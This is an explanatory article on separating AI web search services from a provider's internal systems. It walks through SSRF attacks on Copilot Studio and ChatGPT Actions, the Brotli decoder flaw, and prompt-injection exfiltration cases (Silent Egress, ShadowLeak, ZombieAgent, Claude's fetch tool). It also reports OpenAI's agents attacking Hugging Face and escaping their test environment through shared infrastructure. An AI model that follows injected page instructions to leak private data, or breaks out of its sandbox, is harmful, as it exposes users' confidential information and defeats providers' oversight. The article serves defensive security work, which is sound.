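# Separating web search from an AI provider's own systems: what it protects and what it cannot

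## What does it mean to separate web search from a model provider's systems?

A large language model is trained on text collected before a cut-off date, so on its own it has no information about last week's court ruling or this morning's share price. Web search can supply newer information. The model writes a query, other software runs it, and the results come back as text that the model processes before it answers. ChatGPT and Claude both work this way, and ChatGPT may start a search without being asked.

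The search service takes the model's query, returns results and often fetches the pages as well. It regularly handles text and files from strangers, some of them hostile. The provider, the company that runs the model, holds things that no stranger should reach: its internal networks, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, which amount to the model itself), its users' data, and the credentials (passwords and keys) that its software uses. Separation means running the search service with no route to those internal systems and no credentials for them. An attacker who takes over the service can then search the web from it but cannot use it to reach the provider's internal systems.

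People also use "separation" loosely to mean buying search from an outside company or answering from stored pages. Both are useful, but they solve different problems, and the differences become clear only after following a search from beginning to end.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager gives an assistant her company's contract with Tarn Castings, an invented parts supplier. The contract gives her company an 18% discount in return for exclusivity until 2029, and neither side may disclose the terms. She asks the assistant to check the supplier's reputation online before she renews.

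The model first writes a query, with access to the whole conversation, including the contract. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives examples of how it rewrites a request. When a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". ChatGPT can also use what it has stored about the user. If she once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan ones there. The provider still controls all the data at this point. The risk is that the model will choose words that reveal the contract, such as "Tarn Castings 18% discount exclusive supply 2029", when "Tarn Castings late deliveries" would reveal only that somebody is curious about the company.

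The model cannot send the query itself. It produces a structured request, and the provider's software acts on it. Google Cloud's *Web search*, which documents search for Anthropic's Claude models on Google's cloud, describes how the software detects that the model has stopped to request a tool, recognises that the tool runs on the server, and runs it. The provider can remove information before the query goes out. OpenAI, for example, does not give outside search companies the user's IP address or any account information, though it may give them a rough location based on the IP address. Most failures here are ordinary software errors, such as leaving an identifier attached or using a key with more permissions than search needs. Removing the account number does not remove other details that the model has written into the query, such as a discount.

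Next, the search service returns its results. In the version AWS's *Web Search* describes, each result has a title, an address and a snippet of text. Whoever runs the index controls which results appear, but website owners control the wording, so from here on the material comes from strangers. A rival of Tarn Castings could have planted complaints about the company, or Tarn Castings could have planted praise for itself.

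Snippets are often too short to answer a question, so the search service opens some of the results with its page fetcher, which downloads and reads the page at a given address. Providers tend to treat fetching as a separate action from searching. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as three different actions. Anthropic's *Web tools* also describes separate controls for searching and fetching. When an organisation runs Claude Desktop on another company's cloud, the company serving the model runs the search, while the organisation's own list of permitted outside addresses can control the fetching.

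The page fetcher is the most exposed part of the path. It sends an outbound request (any message that leaves a protected network for an outside server) to an address that a stranger may have supplied, then opens whatever comes back. A malformed PDF can exploit a bug in the software that reads it. With a live fetch, the server's owner sees the request and controls the reply.

Finally, the text enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from. On Google Cloud, the server appends the results to the original request and runs the model again, so what the user sees as one message may come from several runs. The supplier's web page and the confidential contract are now in the same input. The model may then generate another search query, and the software repeats the process until the model generates no more. This loop matters more than any one step because text from a stranger's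 page can now influence the next query, which the model writes with the contract still in its context.

### Four terms for what can go wrong

A trust boundary is a line between systems where something checks whatever crosses. Some boundaries are strict. For example, Google Cloud lets customers draw a security perimeter around a project, and it rejects Claude requests that use web search from inside that perimeter. The supplier check involves at least two boundaries. The first is between the search service and the provider's internal network, where a firewall can enforce a flat rule. The second is between the supplier's web page and the manager's instructions, which a firewall can't separate because the model receives both as text in one input.

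Prompt injection is text in a page or file that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The supplier's site might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to report an excellent delivery record. The page arrived by the normal route and every component worked normally, so nobody had to break into anything.

Data exfiltration means moving private data to someone who should not have it. A web address is a convenient channel because it can carry data at its end. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft* describes an injected instruction that gets an agent to load an attacker's web address with the user's email address added to the end, perhaps as an embedded image that the user never notices. The request itself delivers the data, so the page does not need to display anything. In the contract example,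 the end of the web address would contain the discount.

Server-side request forgery, or SSRF, means tricking a server into sending requests to internal addresses that an outsider cannot reach. Internal networks hold administration pages, databases and, on the large clouds, services that issue temporary credentials to neighbouring machines. Some of these accept requests from anyone already on the network. A page fetcher is a server that downloads the content at an address on request. If it runs inside the internal network, a planted link or a redirect from a harmless-looking page can send it to an internal address, and it will return the contents as if they were a web page.

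### Where the search service can sit

Separating web search from a provider's other systems by design means that the provider runs the search service in a separate network, with separate credentials and a narrow channel through which queries go out and text comes back. The provider can instead run the service on its internal network, alongside the machines that hold user data and serve the model. It can also use vendor search, meaning search that another company runs, which may provide some separation as a side effect.

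The clearest documented case of in-house search is Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, which offers web search with several of OpenAI's GPT models. AWS runs the models there, so AWS is the provider. According to AWS, Amazon built the index and hosts the tool, each of three American regions has its own search and fetch systems, and by default request data does not leave "the AWS boundary" for retrieval. That boundary surrounds AWS as a whole and concerns where customers' data goes. The documentation does not cover whether a hijacked page fetcher could reach other systems inside AWS, so Bedrock's search could be on an internal network or a separate one.

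The closest published description of strict separation is of OpenAI's research environments rather than a search service. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described rebuilding its research environments so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Strict separation of web search requires the same property, but OpenAI claims it there only for the clusters where it trains and tests models, not for the search service behind ChatGPT. Providers may well run search on an isolated network without publicizing it.

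Vendor search is better documented, partly because companies publish lists of the outside firms that process their customers' data. In *Anthropic Trust Center*, Willison (2025) noticed that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list in March 2025. He then asked Claude to search for pelican facts, and the ten results matched Brave's for the same query. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives changes to company policies, captured the list in July 2026. Brave Search was still listed for all products, and TurboPuffer, a search-database company, was listed for all except Claude for Government. Both entries give web search as the purpose.

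OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, search the web through Grounding with Bing, which Microsoft also owns. But Microsoft's *Web search* states that the Data Protection Addendum, the company's standard contract on customer data, does not apply to data sent to Bing. The search is therefore in-house by ownership, although in contractual terms Bing is more like an outside vendor.

OpenAI's own arrangements are less clear. At launch, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* mentioned third-party search providers but did not say how the work was divided among them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing, and adds that ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces do not use it. But the list of data processors that OpenAI updated on July 9, 2026 has no entry for web search, and includes Microsoft and Google only as cloud infrastructure. This is probably because OpenAI strips account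 details from the queries and so does not count them as customer data, though that is a guess. Whatever the reason, a missing entry on such a list is poor evidence that a provider does its own searching.

Outsiders have tried to identify ChatGPT's other search sources. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT relies on Google search for real-time answers, reveals report* (2025) relays reporting by The Information that ChatGPT obtained Google results through SerpApi, a paid scraping service, after Google had refused OpenAI access to its index. It also recounts testimony by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that results from Bing had "significant quality issues". Peec's *ChatGPT search result providers* claims that by September 2026 ChatGPT combined OpenAI's own index with at least eight outside sources, based on traces in the data that ChatGPT's servers send to the browser. Peec is an analytics vendor inferring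 the sources from outside, and it identifies one only as "very likely" Bright Data, so its exact list deserves some doubt. Given OpenAI's own statements, though, it seems safe to say that ChatGPT mixes its own index with outside sources, so one answer can involve several placements at once.

### Live or cached

Search can be live or cached in any of the three placements. Live search sends requests to outside websites when the model makes a query, while cached search uses only pages stored earlier and sends no request to the original site. The riskiest combination for the provider is live search from a service on its internal network. If a vendor answers entirely from its stored index, the vendor receives the query but Tarn Castings' web server gets no request.

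One product can also mix the two. RESONEO, which studies how ChatGPT picks its sources, examined 1,200 of its answers. The firm's co-founder reports in Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack* that the answers drew on an index for discovering pages, a cache of full copies, and a small set of pages that ChatGPT opened live.

Providers differ on whether search is live by default. OpenAI gives developers live search unless they set the `external_web_access` parameter to false. An older preview version of the tool ignores that parameter, so search stays live even when it is set to false. On Bedrock the parameter also defaults to true, but AWS also requires a permission that its standard full-access policy does not include. Without that permission, a request gets an access error for the live web and the model answers from the cache. For now, even customers who grant the permission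 get only cached pages.

ChatGPT has a cached mode too. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes it as a setting for organisations with strict data rules, available on its own or as part of the more restrictive Lockdown Mode. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has also built an offline store of web pages for training its models. In the workspace version, OpenAI counts a query to an outside search company as live, so in cached mode ChatGPT answers from OpenAI's stored pages and sends fewer queries to those companies. OpenAI promises only to reduce the chance of such a query, depending on how the workspace is set up.

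### What there is to protect

When the assistant looks up Tarn Castings, four things are at risk: the provider's systems, the user's private data, other people's websites and the model's judgement. Separation in the strict sense means protecting the provider's systems. If a malicious PDF on the supplier's site takes over the page fetcher, the attacker controls a machine that cannot reach the model weights or other customers' conversations.

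This separation does little against the other risks. The discount can still leak through a search query or the end of a web address, because the search service has to send requests to outside sites. A capable agent with a live connection can still probe or damage someone else's server, even from a perfectly isolated network. The white-on-white sentence about excellent deliveries still reaches the model, because a search service must return outside text to be useful.

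A model provider that buys search results from another company may still download the pages itself. Its page fetcher then stays where it was, and one more company now sees the queries. People confuse vendor search with separation because the index and the crawler that fills it run on the vendor's machines.

With cached search, nothing contacts the supplier's website while the manager waits, so the assistant can't harm that site and an attacker's server receives no request. But a crawler downloaded the page earlier, along with millions of others, and had to open the same malformed files on somebody's network. If that network belongs to the provider, the crawler needs to be separated from the provider's other systems as much as a live page fetcher would. The stored copy also keeps any instructions the page's author put there, as OpenAI warns its customers.

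## How does separation protect the provider's own systems?

An attacker can use a page fetcher to get into the provider's network in two ways. The first is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which the attacker directs a normally working fetcher to an internal address. Researchers have carried out SSRF attacks on products from both Microsoft and OpenAI. The second is to take over the fetcher's machine by sending it a page that exploits a bug in the software that decompresses, parses or displays pages. The best recent evidence for this is a flaw in a common compression library, disclosed in October 2026.

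### Leading the fetcher to an internal address

The usual target is the cloud's metadata service. A program on a rented cloud machine often needs to prove which machine it runs on before it can open a database or a storage folder. The cloud company runs a small service at a fixed address, 169.254.169.254, so that developers don't have to write passwords into their code. Only machines inside the cloud can reach this address. A program that requests a token (a temporary credential) gets one with the machine's permissions, whatever the reason for the request.

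Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant opens a page of delivery statistics for Tarn Castings, and an attacker controls the server. The server replies with a redirect, the standard message that a page has moved, and gives the metadata address as the new location. If the fetcher follows the redirect, it receives a token and returns it as the text of the page. The attacker would still have to get the token out of the manager's conversation. It is easier for the attacker to open their own account, ask the assistant to read the link, and copy the token from the answer. In the two cases that follow, the researchers were customers of the product and could read the results themselves.

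Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* gives the fuller account. In 2024 Tenable, a security company, examined Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom chat assistants. A customer could make the assistant send a web request whenever somebody typed a certain phrase, and could also set the request's headers, the labelled lines sent with it. Microsoft's server therefore sent requests to addresses that an outsider had chosen, which makes the case relevant here even though this was not a search service.

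Microsoft had blocked the metadata address. The researchers got an error when they requested it directly, when they wrote it as a single decimal number, and when they used a domain name that pointed to it. They got past the block by sending the assistant to their own server, which redirected the request to the metadata address. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a second defence. Its metadata service requires a "Metadata: true" header and refuses any request with an "X-Forwarded-For" header, which marks a forwarded request. Copilot Studio added the X-Forwarded-For header automatically, but it also let customers type line breaks into a header. A few extra line breaks pushed X-Forwarded-For into the body of the request, where the metadata service ignored it.

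The metadata service then gave the researchers a token for Azure's management interface. The interface listed two subscriptions tied to the machine's identity, one of which contained an internal database. The same token let them get the database's master keys, which allow reading and writing. According to Tenable's formal advisory, *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024), a firewall blocked requests to the database from outside Azure but accepted them from Copilot Studio, so the researchers sent theirs through the assistant. They could also reach other machines on the same local network without restriction.

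Tenable found no other customers' data that it could immediately access, but customers shared the infrastructure, so damage to it could have affected many of them. Tenable reported the flaw, now CVE-2024-38206, on June 21, 2024, and noticed the first fixes by July 18. Microsoft announced on August 6 that it had fully mitigated the problem. SecurityWeek lists the flaw's severity score as 8.5 out of 10.

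A year later, much the same attack worked on ChatGPT. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found the weakness while building a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user tailors to a particular task. SecurityWeek reported on November 13, 2025, that ChatGPT did not properly check the addresses users supplied in "Actions", the settings that connect a custom GPT to outside services.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* describes how Krut got past two obstacles. First, Actions accepted only encrypted HTTPS addresses, while Azure's metadata service uses plain HTTP. He supplied an HTTPS address that redirected to the metadata service, and OpenAI's server followed the redirect. Second, the request lacked a required header, so he added it through the field for naming an API key, calling his key "Metadata" and giving it the value "true". The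 reply contained a valid token for Azure's management interface, the same kind of credential that had led Tenable to the database. Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme. OpenAI rated it high severity and patched it quickly, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*.

Organisations that run their own chat software have had the same problem. LibreChat is a ChatGPT clone with a similar Actions feature. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48355 · Danny Avila · Librechat* (2025) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user reach addresses open only to LibreChat's server, including cloud metadata services. Version 0.8.1-rc2 fixed it, but *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another SSRF flaw in that version. By default, LibreChat did not restrict which services agents could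 contact, so they could send requests to internal components.

In both the Microsoft and the OpenAI cases a redirect got past a check on the address. Tenable had already used the same trick against three other Azure products. A more careful fetcher can check every redirect and every domain name before it connects, but its programmers then have to anticipate every disguise. A network rule applies at the moment the machine opens a connection. If the fetcher's network carries no traffic to internal addresses, the spelling of the address and the number of redirects make no difference. (The metadata service may need a block of its own, because a machine can often reach it without crossing the ordinary network.)

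Unique AI, which sells an AI platform with a web search tool, describes both kinds of check in its *Security Risk Assessment*. The tool usually opens only addresses that a search engine has returned, but in some modes the model can pick an address itself. Unique AI names SSRF through that feature as the main remaining risk in its crawling. It recommends adding internal address ranges to the tool's blocklist, which by default covers only PDF links, and restricting outgoing traffic with a firewall, a proxy or network policies. The blocklist is the weaker check because the tool follows ordinary redirects, so a blocklist that looked only at the original address would fail much as Microsoft's did. Unique AI considers the risk "effectively neutralized" with both in place, but it leaves its customers to configure the blocklist and verify that the network controls are active.

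### Taking over the software that reads the page

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an attacker make the fetcher send requests to any system it can reach on the network. If the software that handles pages has a bug, an attacker can exploit it to take control of the whole machine.

Reading a web page takes a lot of software. One program decompresses the page and another parses the HTML. Others may open PDFs, fonts and images, and a service that displays pages as a browser would must also run their JavaScript. Strangers supply the input to all of these programs, so a memory error in any of them may let a stranger run their own code.

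Brotli, a compression library from Google, is part of that first step. Web servers compress pages to save bandwidth, and many programs use Brotli to unpack them. IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps, Crash Servers* explains that the decoder treated certain malformed data as incomplete instead of stopping with an error, and kept writing incoming bytes past the end of a small storage area. Without a password, an attacker could use this to crash the program, read parts of its memory or, in some cases, run code. Khai Tran and Sylvie Mayer of OpenAI's Codex Security team found the flaw while testing OpenAI's internal systems.

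A page fetcher is at risk from the replies it receives, although much of the news coverage was about servers that receive malicious data. OpenAI warned that a malicious server could compromise an unpatched program just by replying to it. ITmedia's *OSを更新しても防げない*, a Japanese report on Tenable's analysis, notes that the standard download function in Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript on servers, unpacks Brotli replies automatically, so a developer could have a vulnerable fetcher without choosing to use Brotli. Hacktron's *Node2Shell* adds that several common Python download tools do the same when a Brotli package is present, and that the security company Imperva confirmed the attack through the Node.js function. Administrators who could not update at once could set their servers to refuse compressed requests, but this does not protect against compressed replies.

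Relying on updates alone is risky, as the history of this fix shows. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* reports that a Google engineer corrected the code in February 2026 and described the change only as one to "detect and report invalid stream earlier". The maintainers had not recognised it as a security fix, and no official version of Brotli included it until October. According to Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026), the correction was in public code for those eight months, where an attacker could have studied it. A provider that installed every official release on the day it came out would have stayed vulnerable throughout. Even after October, updating the operating system was not enough, because programs such as Node.js carry their own copy of the decoder.

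It is harder to say how dangerous the flaw was in practice. Imperva needed several attempts to run code on an official build of Node.js, and an exploit has to match the particular build. Versions written in the Go language could crash but not overwrite memory. Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux, said it knew of no reliable public exploit for running code. But ELLIO, a threat intelligence firm, reported real attack traffic on October 26 and said the public exploit used in it worked on vulnerable builds. Rojas (2026), in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*, reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed active exploitation and gave federal civilian agencies until November 10 to patch.

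ELLIO's sensors recorded attacks arriving at servers, which doesn't show that anyone has attacked a page fetcher this way. But fetchers can contain the same decoder, and Imperva has demonstrated this route of attack. A provider would be unwise to assume that its fetcher will never open a page that takes it over.

### What an intruder finds on a separate network

Separation is meant to limit the damage when one of these attacks succeeds. The Copilot Studio case is useful for testing each part of that separation because Tenable recorded what each step of the attack depended on.

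The provider starts by giving the search service its own cloud account and network, which can reach the public internet but not internal systems. The firewall around Microsoft's database accepted Copilot Studio's requests because they came from Microsoft's infrastructure. A fetcher on a properly separate network would be outside the address range that such a firewall accepts, so the master keys would not have been enough to access the database from there. There would also be no internal machines on the fetcher's network.

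Network rules may not stop an attacker from using a stolen token from their own computer, because a cloud's management interface is normally on the public internet. The search service should therefore have no standing credentials, meaning permissions that remain available whether or not the current job needs them. The token in Copilot Studio was temporary, but the permissions behind it were permanent, so the researchers could always request another. A page fetcher doesn't need to open databases or list the company's cloud resources. If its machine has no such permissions, a stolen token gives access to nothing of value. Where the search service must hold a key, for example to pay an outside search company, that key should allow only searches, though a thief could still use it to run up a bill.

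Separation in the program's code is weaker than separation by network and permissions. Unique AI rates the danger of web search reaching its internal document store as very low, arguing that the search tool is a standalone package that neither references nor calls the internal services. That argument is reasonable as long as the tool runs as written. But an intruder who has exploited a decompression bug runs different code and can try every address the machine can reach. Only the network and the machine's permissions then limit what the intruder can do.

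Search results must still get back to the model, and an intruder can try to use the channel that carries them. A hijacked search service is as dangerous to the provider's internal systems as any other malicious server. If it can send back PDFs, images or compressed pages, software inside the provider's network has to open them, and the attacker can use the same Brotli flaw again there.

A narrow, text-only format for replies prevents most of that. Each result might have a title, an address and a passage, all in uncompressed text with a maximum length, and the internal software would reject anything else. It would also open every connection itself, so that the search service could answer requests but never start one. Unique AI's tool does part of this. It converts pages to simply formatted text, cuts them to a set length, and refuses PDFs, Office documents, images, audio and video. Refusing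 PDFs can exclude useful sources, and Tarn Castings' annual report may well be a PDF. A separate search service could open the PDF itself and send only the text. The internal software would still have to read that text, but a program that reads three plain fields is far easier to write correctly than one that reads PDFs. The text may still contain instructions aimed at the model, which can work without a software flaw.

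The last measure is to open each page, or each user's batch of pages, in a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) and destroy it afterwards. An intruder then loses access within minutes, and until then finds only one user's query instead of thousands. Virtual machines don't provide perfect isolation. OpenAI found ways out of some in its own tests, as it acknowledged in a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces.

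For this reason, providers put one barrier inside another. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI says the layers in OpenAI's research environments include restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters and a divided network. It also describes a flaw in Kata Containers, open-source software that runs each container (a packaged program with its own files) inside a small virtual machine. The flaw let someone in the container run code with full privileges in the virtual machine, but as far as anyone knew when the notice came out in February 2026, it did not endanger the host computer or the other containers.

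### OpenAI's network rules of August 2026

OpenAI included several of these measures in the rules it adopted for its research environments after the Hugging Face attack. The central requirement is that no single compromise may give access to the internet or other internal networks.

The rules also require stronger sandboxes, meaning closed environments, for work that runs code from a model or another untrusted source. OpenAI extended this requirement to software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output. For example, a decompression library written by reputable engineers is trusted code, so a rule about untrusted code alone would not cover it. It still needs a sandbox because of the data it handles. This extension is the part most relevant to web search because the same reasoning applies to a page fetcher, although OpenAI wrote the rule with model outputs in mind.

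OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, a change that Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also highlights. None of this was complete in August, when OpenAI said it had "started implementing" the requirements and many workloads for Astra, its most capable model in development, were still paused until they could meet them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports the same rules from OpenAI's announcement, so it is evidence of what OpenAI promised, but not that the controls work.

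In October the company stated a tougher standard. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, the boundary around an agent must now hold even against the agent's sustained and sophisticated attempts to get through it. Unlike the August rule, which concerns how many things have to go wrong, this standard concerns how hard somebody is trying to make them go wrong.

The words "by itself" in the August rule mean that an intruder needs at least two failures. That is a large improvement if the failures are unrelated, but sometimes they are related. One administrator's password may work on both sides of the boundary, or one system may install software on both. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026 by exploiting shared infrastructure.

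### Why the risk does not fall tenfold

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared failure can matter. Suppose an attacker has a 0.10 probability of taking over the search service in any year. If that happens, the attacker reaches the provider's internal systems with probability 0.5 without separation and 0.05 with it.

A shared failure can also expose the internal systems. In this example, an attacker has a 0.02 probability each year of stealing an administrator's credential that is valid on both sides, whether or not anyone has attacked the search service. The attacker can then log in to the internal systems directly, so separation makes no difference.

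The provider stays safe for the year only if neither thing happens. Treating the two as independent, the yearly risk is one minus the probability of escaping both:

- Without separation: 1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.02) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069, or about 6.9%.
- With separation: 1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 0.0249, or about 2.5%.

The risk that comes through the search service falls tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%. But the total risk falls less than threefold, because the 2% risk from the shared credential is unchanged. That 2% is now about four-fifths of the total.

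This changes what the provider should do next. The table continues the invented example with two possible improvements.

| Arrangement | Risk through the search service | Risk from the shared failure | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Separation | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Separation, with crossing ten times harder again | 0.05% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Separation, with the shared failure ten times rarer | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

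Another tenfold improvement to the boundary would take a lot of engineering and reduce the risk by about half a percentage point. Giving administrators different credentials for the two sides might take much less work, and if it made the shared failure ten times rarer, it would reduce the risk by nearly two points.

Assuming the two events are independent hardly affects these totals, because both are rare and seldom fall in the same year. The inputs matter much more, and the least certain is probably the 0.05, because it depends on every measure in the previous part working as intended. If a forgotten network route or an overly broad permission raised it to 0.2, the yearly risk with separation would be about 4.0%. Separation would then remove about 2.9 percentage points of risk, roughly two-thirds of the 4.4 points the provider had counted on.

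A real provider would also have to count more than one shared failure. Besides administrators' credentials, the two sides may share a system for deploying software, a logging service or a server that looks up domain names. They may also run the same vulnerable library. If the internal software unpacks compressed replies from the search service, an attacker can use a flaw like the one in Brotli to break into both sides in turn. The probability of the second break-in is then much higher than the 0.05 in the example.

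## Can it stop private data from leaving in a web request?

Separation keeps an intruder out of the provider's internal systems, but it doesn't stop the model from putting private data into a web address or a search query. Cached search prevents this leak. Some providers also use a weaker measure: they allow live requests only to addresses that were already public.

### How the discount reaches a stranger's server

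Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant opens a page about Tarn Castings that an attacker wrote. In hidden text, the attacker instructs AI assistants to confirm the customer's terms by opening a second page on the same site and adding those terms to the end of its address. The contract is in the model's context. If the model follows the instruction, it requests an address ending in `?terms=18-percent-2029`. The attacker can then check the server's log to find the discount and the year the deal ends.

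Moving the page fetcher to a separate network with no credentials does not stop this leak. The model generates the same address, the narrow channel passes it on as an ordinary page request, and the fetcher sends it. The discount still appears in the attacker's log, though the request comes from a different sender. The fetcher doesn't need access to the contract because the model has already copied the important part into the address. A firewall around the search service won't block the request either if the service is allowed to open any public website.

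A search query can carry the same text, but it normally goes to a search company, not to the attacker. It is just as dangerous if the attacker runs the server that answers it. The search company's ability to see queries is a separate problem.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this attack works. The eBay team put a secret in the context of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked it to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the secret to a collection server. They varied where the instruction appeared, whether the page came through redirects, and whether the secret was sent whole or in four pieces. The model contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the attack. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the model never contacted the server.

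The researchers made the attack easy on purpose. The secret was in plain view and the model had almost no other instructions. They didn't test any of the large commercial models, which may refuse more often.

Splitting the secret across several requests made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the paper's configurations, the model contacted the server in about 77% of runs when the secret was split, against 99% when it was sent whole. But each split request held only four characters, so a filter looking for a complete password would miss it. The paper's measure of how well splitting hides the data is less convincing, because the reported results are impossible under the paper's own definition: sensitive data appears in the first request in 26% of the split runs, but in the first three requests in only 16%.

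The team then compared defences, with 30 runs of each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference, and combining the two measures reduced the rate to 57%. With a short list of permitted domains, the model tried to send the secret in every run, but no request got through. This was almost guaranteed because the attacker's domain was not on the list, but the network rule worked without relying on the model to resist the attack.

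### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT had the same weakness in 2025. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Radware tested Deep Research with access to the web and a Gmail inbox.

The attacker sent the victim an email about a company restructuring. It contained instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and then open a "public employee lookup" page with those details in the web address. An attacker could hide such instructions in tiny or white text. The victim only had to ask the agent for research on the day's emails to trigger the attack.

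Radware's first attempts failed because the agent treated a plain request for personal data as malicious. Telling it to retry after errors sometimes made it send a web request, but often without the data. The version that worked told the agent to convert the details into Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters, claiming this was for security. The model converted the details before passing the address to the software that sends requests, so the software received a string that looked meaningless.

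In earlier attacks of this kind, the user's own browser loaded an image from the attacker's server, and an employer's web gateway or monitoring software could have detected the request. With ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's cloud, so the employer's defences could not intercept it and the user saw nothing on the screen. Radware found that the agent could open any address, although ChatGPT already restricted where images could come from. Only OpenAI could block the leak, and it had to do so by controlling which addresses the agent could open. Moving the browsing tool to another of OpenAI's networks would not have stopped the attack.

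Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email with the same wording and reports a 50% success rate. Neither source gives the number of trials, and Radware had several versions of the email, so the two rates may be for different versions. Even a 50% rate would be enough for an attacker who can send the email to a thousand people. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August and acknowledged it on September 3.

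### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why letting the agent open pages only on trusted sites is not enough. Many reputable sites have links that redirect elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's server. A strict list of trusted sites also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

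Some trusted sites will also store the data for the attacker, and Willison has collected several cases. Superhuman, an email program, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form saves any data sent in its web address. An attacker could therefore get the program's AI to submit private emails to the attacker's own form. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could reach only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. Researchers at PromptArmor had the agent upload files there using an attacker's account key, which put the files in the attacker's account.

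OpenAI's link check applies to the exact address instead of the site. An OpenAI crawler records public addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software checks whether the crawler has already recorded it. If so, the agent can go ahead. If not, the software directs the agent to another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The address ending in `?terms=18-percent-2029` would fail because the crawler would have had no reason to record it. OpenAI calls this system Safe Url and says it covers searches as well as page visits in Deep Research. It guards against leaks through the address, but other defences are needed to check whether the page is truthful or safe.

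The check stops the model from writing data into an address, but the model can still choose which address to open, and that choice can carry information too. Suppose the model may open any of N addresses, and the attacker can see which one it opened. One request can then distinguish at most N messages, which is log2(N) bits. A series of k requests can distinguish at most N^k messages, or

k × log2(N) bits.

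With two addresses, each request can answer one yes-or-no question. With 37 (one for each letter and digit, plus one for a space), each request carries up to 5.2 bits and can spell one character. Only addresses whose visits the attacker can observe count towards N, so the millions of public pages on other people's servers don't help. (Timing can leak a little more, and so can the absence of a request. The formula covers only the choice of address.)

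Radware had already used this method in practice. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to an address it had been given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around the rule by supplying a ready-made address for every character. The agent found a name in the inbox and spelled it out by opening the address for each character in turn, without altering any. Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

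The link check makes the trick harder, because the crawler must have seen every address in the alphabet beforehand. But anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 indexed pages already, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who first reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. The post says OpenAI's technical paper on the link check acknowledges the same gap.

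The post suggests saving each page for a few minutes or stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to spell a word with repeated letters. The attacker could then use a different set of pages for each position in the word, as Radware did to keep its characters in order. Ten positions would need 360 pages to cover letters and digits, which a determined site owner could create.

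Claude's fetch tool had a similar gap. Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison recounted in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had built a site that asked Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through the alphabet, with each page linking to the next set of letters. The site obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

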